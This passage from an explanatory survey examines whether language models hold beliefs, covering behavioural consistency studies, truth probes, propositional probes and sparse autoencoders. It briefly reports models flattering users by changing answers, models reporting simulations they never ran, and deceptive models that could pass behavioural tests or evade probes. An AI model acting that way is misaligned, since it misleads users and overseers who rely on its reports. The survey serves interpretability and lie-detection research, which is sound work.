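For example, they fitted this to thresholds and costs, then predicted the bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and tried both kinds of transfer together. The strongest models remained highly predictable, with near-perfect rankings and an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is better evidence for a common belief than the first result, because knowing only a model's habits on one question would help little in predicting its answers to a new one.

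The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the more capable ones were generally more predictable. In the weaker models, the chance of acting rose only loosely with z. Their switching points also depended on the framing, and were often at a higher probability when the action was a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra. The difference in predictability between weaker and stronger models may be larger than measured, because the study dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra.

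For the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model how likely an event is therefore reveals most of its view, at least in tasks like these, where it has no obvious reason to mislead.

### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to examine whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through 30 cases per domain, five times each, without asking for a probability. They then sampled five probability estimates from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 estimates for each model in each domain.

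Typically, about half of the variation among estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning in one run might emphasize the patient's age, and in another his lack of diabetes, leading to different estimates. The weights and the patient's profile therefore did not fix the belief by themselves. Answers from one run still helped to predict decisions in another, though usually less well than answers from the same run.

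Runs of the same model seem to start from a common leaning and then diverge, so a perfect reading of the weights would reveal the leaning but not the opinion a particular run reaches. Much of the difference between runs is in the text they have written, which anyone can read.

### Where the answers come apart

Other studies have found less consistency. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wilder co-authored, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. It tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical datasets.

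Their main test checks whether a model uses information that it doesn't report. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects everything the model has gathered about them, the patients it diagnoses should be sick no more often than the ones it doesn't. If they are sick more often, the model's decisions used information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was sick by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 or 6% for the others. Smolin and Wilder later repeated the test using z, inferred from all 16 answers, instead of a single stated figure. They found that decisions by highly capable models contained little information beyond z.

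A model's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. If a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, of which exactly one will pay out $1. It would then be certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and an agent is open to one exactly when its probabilities break the basic axioms of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on a review site. When they asked related questions in separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke the axioms in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and axiom. When they asked them in a single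 chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent common representation behind their separate chats. If they are right, that matters a great deal for inspection, because an investigator would hope to find such a representation. But the evidence for their conclusion is suggestive at best. Random variation in the answers can break an axiom while hardly affecting the order in which a model ranks its cases, so models could score well on concordance and badly on tests of the axioms. The tasks also differ, because the kidney questions supply the evidence in the prompt, while a forecast about a film depends more on what the model has retained from training, which is closer to a standing belief. Coherent answers within one chat don't show much about belief either, because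 a model that can see its earlier figures only needs arithmetic to make the next one fit.

Beliefs should also change in response to new evidence by the amount Bayes' theorem specifies. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' updated probabilities with those implied by the models' own earlier figures, and found that the models did not consistently follow the theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models from five families that had gone through pre-training only, and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following it.

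Written reasoning helps too. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional families of proteins, gave models the exact probabilities that govern them, and asked for updated beliefs after each simulated experiment. Without reasoning, all five models made large errors, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both released in 2026. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct answers, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as an ideal calculator would. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed until it had a tool for running code, and models reported the results of simulations they had never run. The newer models therefore still fail when they have to answer immediately, and when they succeed, they may be working out a coherent answer as they write rather than recalling one they already had.

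*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tests more directly whether a model can keep something in mind that it hasn't written down. The experimenters told a model to secretly choose a target and then answer a user's yes-or-no questions about it. The model's implicit choice shifted from turn to turn. A model can give a run of plausible answers without having settled on a target, which a person playing honestly would do before the first question.

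### Telling a user's belief from a fact

Other experiments test which beliefs a model attributes to people. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark, which includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the version published in 2025, covers 24 models. On statements of the form "I believe that X", GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when X was true to 64.4% when X was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to a Nature Asia press release, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the believer was a third person ("Mary believes that X"), the drop for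 the newer models was only 1.6%. These models can evidently represent a false belief as somebody's belief, so their difficulty with "I believe" needs another explanation.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families the same task with 18 different phrases introducing a claim. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The models often checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question. Across four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and an instruction to check them lowered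 it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so it is unclear how far the problem persists in those.

These results are weak evidence about whether models have beliefs of their own, because a model could have many beliefs and still misread a question about someone else's. But the question is the same whether X is true or false, so a model whose answers change with the truth of X must be responding to something correlated with truth. That could be a judgment that X is false, or only a sign that people rarely assert X.

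### What behaviour cannot settle

The number z is an observer's estimate, and the method doesn't show where, or whether, the model represents it. Two systems could answer questions about kidney patients in different ways. One estimates a patient's risk once, represents it along a single direction in its activations and uses that direction to answer every question. The other has a separate mechanism for each type of question, and each mechanism has learned to weigh age, blood pressure and other factors sensibly. Both systems will give high probabilities to the patients most at risk and accept bets on them, so a single z could predict either one well. Only the first contains a single risk estimate that an investigator could find, read and change.

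The second system also suggests that stronger models may look more coherent just because their answers track the evidence better. Answers that track the same evidence will agree with one another even if they have no common source inside the model. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of a common source. If a model overrated the same patient's risk in all 16 answers, they would be more likely to come from a single estimate, although separate mechanisms can learn the same bias from the same training text.

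The success with new framings makes a strict version of the second system less plausible, since it is hard to see how a model could have a ready-made mechanism for every threshold and bet. But Smolin and Wilder prompted the models to give their reasoning first, so a model could also estimate the risk afresh in each reply, write it down and then apply the rule in the question. The estimate would be real and would guide the decision, but an investigator would find it in the text. The weights can't contain a belief about this patient in any case, because he first appears in the prompt. At most they contain the general medical knowledge that leads to similar estimates each time. By contrast, a model has to supply a claim such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" from its weights, and these experiments don't test how it does so.

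A model can also behave consistently while pretending to hold a belief. Yamin and colleagues' two conditions are that the model's decisions carry no extra information and that they shift in the right direction with the stated probability. They prove that nothing more can be tested from outside without assumptions about the model's goals. A model that passes is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some roughly rational agent that holds the belief it reports. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it. A model that was capable enough at deception would also pass, even if its activations still separated the true answer from the one it gave.

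## Probes for truth and for whole statements

A model that gives false answers may still process true and false statements differently. To test this, researchers record the model's activations on many true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which statements are true. Probes do this well for simple factual statements, but researchers find it harder to establish what property the probes detect and whether the model uses it.

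### How to train and read a probe

The researcher starts with a list of statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with about half of them false. The model processes each statement, and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector at one layer, usually at the last token, because the model computes the vectors at earlier tokens without the words that follow. Each statement becomes a vector x with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false.

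A linear probe then computes

p = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is a number that shifts the threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe outputs 0.5 when θ·x + b is 0, about 0.95 when it is 3, and about 0.05 when it is −3. Training adjusts θ and b until p is close to the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The resulting θ is a candidate for the model's "truth direction". A simpler method, mass-mean probing, takes the average vector of the true statements and subtracts the average vector of the false ones.

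A linear probe's success on its training statements means very little when the vectors have more dimensions than there are statements, because the probe can then fit almost any labelling, even a random one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 statements about cities, using vectors of 4,096 numbers, so they scored the probes on 478 statements left out of training. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

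Even a perfect probe doesn't necessarily report the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can do very well by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels, whatever the model itself does with the information.

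### How a probe can read negation backwards

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers. The first is positive when a statement is true, and the second is positive when the place names in the statement belong together, even if it contains "not". A researcher trains a mass-mean probe only on statements without "not", represented here by the first two rows of the table. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements points along (1, 2), so the probe uses θ = (1, 2), with b = 0.

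| Statement about the Golden Gate Bridge | Truth | Activation | θ·x | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in San Francisco | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.99 |
| It is in Oakland | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.01 |
| It is not in Oakland | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.05 |
| It is not in San Francisco | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

The probe classifies both plain statements correctly but is confidently wrong about both negated ones. In the plain statements the two numbers always have the same sign, so the training data can't show which one tracks truth, and the probe relies more on the second because it varies more. If the probe is trained on all four statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). This gives θ = (1, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

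This result depends on the size of the second number. If it were only 1 or −1, the probe trained on plain statements would use θ = (1, 1) and give both negated statements a score of 0. If it were closer to 0, the probe would classify them correctly.

### Two early methods and where they failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on activations from OPT 6.7B, an open model from Facebook. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a single direction. It did well when they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which it couldn't have done just by learning facts about one topic.

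Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%. They then inserted "not" into some of the statements. On scientific facts, accuracy dropped from just over 80% to between 37% and 41%, depending on the layer. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the probes tended to swap true and false on these statements, as in the table. When they added the plain versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts still reached only 53% to 60%.

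Burns and colleagues had meanwhile proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Writing p⁺ for the probe's output on the first and p⁻ for its output on the second, training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

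The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this loss alone, a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement. The confidence loss prevents this because it falls as the smaller of the two probabilities approaches 0.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
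| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a CCS probe gets a lower loss by outputting 99% even if the model considers the claim only 60% likely, as the last two rows show. At best, the probe can show which statement of a pair the model accepts, not how firmly.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than asking the models directly. If that is right, the activations sometimes contained the correct answer when the output did not. Accuracy was lower, at 62.1%, for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design that current chatbots use.

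On LLaMA 30B, CCS did almost no better than chance, with accuracies of 50% to 57%. Its losses were very low, so the probes had met the method's training objective. At one layer the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave plain sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although about half of each were true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to remove this cue. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment, but it didn't work on their statements.

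Better adjustments might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann think coherence still couldn't single out truth. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't always add up to 1, as they do for truth. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary one with the same loss. They also found that unsupervised probes fail when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the statements (both results are summarised in Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*).

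Labels give only limited help in training a probe for truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear and known, and most of those are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would still score well on the labeled statements. But it would misjudge disputed or unpopular claims, which an investigator would most want to check.

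### The geometry of truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark answered part of this criticism in *The Geometry of Truth*, first released in 2023. They wrote simple statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means, and located where the model stores information about a statement's truth by experimenting on its activations. A linear probe trained on plain and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. A probe trained only on plain statements still failed on negated ones.

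Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They approximated the activation for each statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·π·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and π is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true among plain statements and from true to false among negated ones. (The two-number example above has this form, with μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).) A probe that sees only plain statements learns a mixture of the two directions.

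When Bürger and colleagues left a topic out of training, t_G still separated its true statements from its false ones almost perfectly, whether or not the statements were negated. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on statements in German. The same two directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on factual statements and on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios. These results are much better evidence of uniformity than the earlier probes provided.

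Bürger and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Poulis and colleagues examined all 32 layers of a later version and found that the balance between t_P and t_G changes with depth. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%, close to the four-to-one ratio in the example. The two were equal at layer 12, and t_G accounted for more after that. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained only on plain statements almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, giving an AUROC near 0.

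The direction t_P is positive for both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", so it may record only that Paris and France are associated. On this interpretation, the early layers recall the association, and only the middle layers combine it with "not" to produce something that depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. A probe on the early layers would then be detecting an association between concepts, even if it did well on sentences without "not".

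### Where truth directions stop working

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that simple supervised probes generalise well across logical transformations of statements. Poulis and colleagues report that the same probes did less well on large collections of exam and trivia questions. These questions differ from statements about cities in several ways, so the team varied only the number of steps needed to check a statement.

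A probe trained on single facts about cities handled negations and pairs of facts, but failed on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained usable information. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Similarly, truth was easy to read for sums with one operation and much harder for those with two or three.

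Some probes transferred surprisingly well. At layer 25, a probe trained only on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" classified the simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common besides being correct or incorrect, though a direction for "looks like an error" would explain the result equally well.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were nearly at right angles in many layers, so an investigator would need separate probes for a model that is just reading and a model that has been asked to judge. A model asked to judge is also about to answer, so its probe may partly detect a coming "yes". The researchers tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters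 and looked only at the last token. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, worked mainly with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and common moral judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but did badly on two kinds of lying.

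The probes' more worrying failure involved flattery. The experimenters asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after introducing the user as someone with, say, a doctorate in mathematics who favoured a particular answer. Sometimes the model changed its answer to match. Probes trained on ordinary truths could hardly tell these changed answers from the ones the model kept, with an AUROC of 0.62, or 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The AUROC was 0.74 in versions of both models that had only been pre-trained, which suggests that the later training that turns a model into a chatbot makes it represent flattery less like other falsehoods.

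The probes may miss a belief the model still has. Or the model may treat the new answer as true once a mathematician disagrees with its first one, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it counts the model's first answer as its real belief.

The second failure is less damaging than it looks, because a probe that tracked truth should do badly on this test. The experimenters told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a true statement count as the lie and so reversed the labels.

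Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer to a new domain, because the probe may pick up a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all the domains together and it did well on all of them, so some direction separates true cases from false ones in every domain tested. This is weaker evidence of uniformity than transfer to a new domain would be, because the researchers had supplied labels for each domain in advance, and an investigator who wanted to detect flattery this way would have needed examples of it first.

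### Whose belief the probe is reading

Truth directions also respond to the surrounding text. Schouten and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a school science question, some premises and a proposed answer, then applied a probe to the answer. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there support "December" as the month with the shortest days. With a probe trained on examples without premises, supporting premises raised the average probability of the answer from 0.50 to 0.78, and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24. The direction therefore reflects inferences from the text, as one would want from an occurrent belief.

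Premises made of random characters shifted the same probe's output by about as much as real ones, and unrelated premises shifted it by 90% as much. Training on examples that included premises roughly halved these errors. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe worked better than chance and also ignored the premises. Such a layer would be the natural place to read the model's assessment of a statement before the surrounding text affects it, which is the nearest thing in activations to a standing belief.

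In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues used short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes on individual attention heads could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed. Many heads mainly encoded what was true, while a smaller group encoded both.

Given a story in which Anna believes a red cup is blue, capable models answer correctly about both her belief and the cup's real colour. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that the colour occupies the same "slot" in the activations for both kinds of question, and that a separate mechanism selects between Anna's view and reality. They tested this by taking the part of the activations that carried the colour for one kind of question and putting it into the activations for the other.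 According to Steele's summary, this moved the readout 87% to 95% of the way in three open models. The selecting mechanism hardly transferred.

A probe on that slot would output "blue" or "red" without showing whether this is Anna's opinion or a fact of the story. If models handle their own view of the world similarly, then reading the content of a belief and finding out who holds it are separate problems, and a truth probe may solve neither. A "truth" direction could equally track what is true in the story, or what the user or a typical writer believes.

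### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

A probe alone can't show that a state meets the use criterion, so researchers also have to alter the state. The best-known demonstration uses a case where the right answer is known exactly.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves alone, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, as *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) recounts. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different board state, the model's predictions shifted to moves legal in that state.

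The alteration is a strong test because changing the colour of one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs. A model that had only memorised common sequences would be unlikely to change its predictions to match the altered board. Othello-GPT seems to have an internal state that tracks the board and guides its moves, so in this domain it meets the accuracy and use criteria. But the board has only 64 squares, and the researchers knew what to look for on each of them.

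Hidden Markov models, simple random processes that switch between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step, provide another controlled test. Suppose state A emits "0" with probability 0.9 and state B emits it with probability 0.2. An observer who considers the states equally likely and then sees "0" should raise the probability of A to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Researchers can calculate this ideal belief at every step and look for it in a model.

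*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this with ordinary pretrained language models that had read at least 15,000 symbols from such a process. A linear probe fitted at 1,000 positions recovered the ideal belief at 4,000 others. The experimenters also checked whether the probe was reading only the model's prediction for the next symbol, since different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same prediction. In a case where the belief and the prediction should carry the same information, the activations showed nothing beyond the prediction, as they should.

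Even when a probe could recover the ideal belief, the model didn't always rely on it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used the same kind of process, but also copied activations from one run into another to see whether the model's predictions would change to match. In the first few layers, probes recovered the belief well, but replacing the whole vector there didn't shift the predictions as expected. Perhaps later layers gather the same information again from other tokens. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the intervention failed entirely even though the probe succeeded.

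The evidence that models use truth directions is mixed. Marks and Tegmark moved the activations of false statements along their direction and made the model more likely to call them true. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of premises in Llama 2 13B from true towards false, and the probability of conclusions that followed from them fell by up to ten percentage points. They measured that probability with the same direction, so the result shows that the direction takes part in inference inside the model, but not that it affects what the model writes. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly less accurate, so the direction that best satisfies uniformity may do worst on use.

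Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together and reached more favourable conclusions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

- **Accuracy:** large models distinguished true from false statements well.
- **Use:** steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did.
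- **Coherence:** this was only moderate across the models.
- **Uniformity:** probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains.

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines beliefs by the role they play.

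Ying and colleagues' steering results don't necessarily contradict this, since an intervention can reliably change a model's behaviour without making its answers more accurate. But moderate coherence is a limitation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein gave coherence little weight on its own because they expected many structures in a model to be approximately coherent in the sense that current probes test. A state that falls short even of that test fits belief poorly, though people's beliefs fall short of it too. Mendozza and Søgaard's results are the best support so far for belief-like representations of truth.

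### From a truth score to a statement

A truth probe assigns a number to a sentence that someone has already written, so it can't reveal what the model represents beyond the statements people have thought to test. Finding that requires a decoder that generates the statements itself.

Li, Nye and Andreas probed language models for whole propositions in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). One of their tests used texts that state what each beaker in a row holds, then describe someone pouring and mixing the contents. For each beaker, the experimenters wrote a sentence for every possible content and encoded each sentence as a vector. A probe then compared these vectors with the language model's activations at the words that first described the beaker, and selected the best match. The probe could pick out a whole proposition, such as "the second beaker has three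 green", but only because the experimenters could list every candidate and knew that exactly one was true for each beaker.

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed propositional probes in 2024 to build statements from their parts. Given the text "Ana lives in Lima. Ben lives in Oslo," one probe can detect the names and another the cities, but the method also has to recover which name goes with which city. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

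Models seem to keep track of which words belong together by attaching a kind of tag to each group of words. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, several studies by Feng and Steinhardt and others found a signal in the residual stream that records the order of the groups. As a simplified example, suppose a text says that Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo. The activations at "Ana" and "Lima" both contain the tag (1, 0), and those at "Ben" and "Oslo" both contain (0, 1). The dot product of the tags is 1 for Ana and Lima and 0 for Ana and Oslo. A propositional probe finds the names and cities, compares their tags, and outputs "lives in(Ana, Lima)" and "lives in(Ben, Oslo)".

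A probe can show what a text says even when the model's associations suggest otherwise. In an example from *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), a text says that the person living in Canada is female, and the reader can work out that this person is the CEO. A stereotype would link "CEO" with "male", so a decoder that outputs "female" must be using what the text says about this CEO. Feng and colleagues found that their probes could match the text in such cases even when the model's answers did not. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, though their training texts followed simple templates.

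Propositional probes come closer than any other probes to reading explicit statements out of a model, but the researchers fixed the possible relations and attributes beforehand and trained a detector for each kind. The probes therefore could not report a statement involving a relation that was not on the list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* found that the part of activation space that encodes binding keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled, but its position varies from one context to another. A decoder for ordinary text would also have to locate that part each time.

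The tags also help explain how models answer questions about characters' beliefs. Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that a model assigns ordering tags to characters, objects and the objects' states. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model first retrieves the tag of the right state and then uses that tag to retrieve the word for the state. If the text says one character can see another, the model also creates a tag for this relation and uses it to update what the first character believes.

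Under this mechanism, the model assembles the full statement about a character's belief only when a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reached a similar conclusion about objects that move between boxes. The models it tested tended to work out a box's contents from the relevant parts of the text when asked, rather than keep a running record of every box. A probe for a complete list of propositions may therefore find only their parts if it is applied before the question appears.

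These propositions also all come from the prompt, whereas the location of the Golden Gate Bridge has to come from the model's weights. A propositional probe might detect that fact once a prompt had brought it into the activations, but it could not find claims in the weights that no prompt had brought into the activations.

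## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without any labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. With a probe, researchers must first name the property they are looking for, such as truth or the city where a character lives.

### Why look for features nobody has named

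Othello-GPT represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, but researchers first assumed that it had features such as "black has a piece on this square". A direction for the current player's pieces indicates black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black pieces can't use it across a whole game. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that dictionary learning would not have required anyone to guess the right description. The method can still miss features, however, and they cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board.

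This problem is harder for an investigator checking a chatbot for deception, because nobody knows in advance what deception would look like in the activations. Each new probe also needs its own set of labelled examples, whereas a single SAE provides millions of features, and a few well-chosen prompts are often enough to find the relevant ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes an activation x from one place in a language model, computes a strength for each feature in its dictionary, and tries to rebuild x from those features:

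f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F·d_F + c

The first line is the encoder, which produces the list of strengths f. The second line is the reconstruction x̂, a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions d₁ to d_F plus a constant vector c. To allow for superposition, F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts W_enc, b, c and the directions to reduce the average of

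loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. The aim is to limit the number of active features, but standard training methods can't minimise that number directly because it changes in jumps. One newer design, the TopK SAE, limits it by keeping only the k largest strengths for each token and setting the rest to zero.

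This version of the loss assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, so they multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the strengths any sparser.

Suppose the activation at "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" is x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, and c is zero.

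| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | Bias b | Strength f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooking | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | −1.5 | 0 |

The cooking direction overlaps with the San Francisco direction, so its dot product with x is 1.4 even though the text isn't about cooking. The bias brings this below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The reconstruction is 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (3, 4), which is exact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

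Without the bias, cooking would be active at 1.4, the reconstruction would be (2.16, 5.12), and the loss would rise to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Training therefore favors learning the bias. It also favors strengths that are slightly too low, because 2.95 and 3.95 give a loss of 0.695, a little better than the correct values. This effect, known as shrinkage, makes SAEs of this type systematically underestimate how strongly features are present.

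After training, researchers choose the names in the left-hand column by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, often with the help of another language model.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic showed that SAEs could find understandable features in a transformer with a single layer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, because they expected to find abstract features there.

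They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

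In the largest dictionary, for example, the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" responds to the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" as part of the name of a particular bridge, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

To check the labels, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They tested four features with straightforward meanings, including the one for the bridge, using about 1,000 activations of each. When a feature was strongly active, the text nearly always matched its description. Weaker activations were less specific, and the bridge feature was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings show whether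 the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

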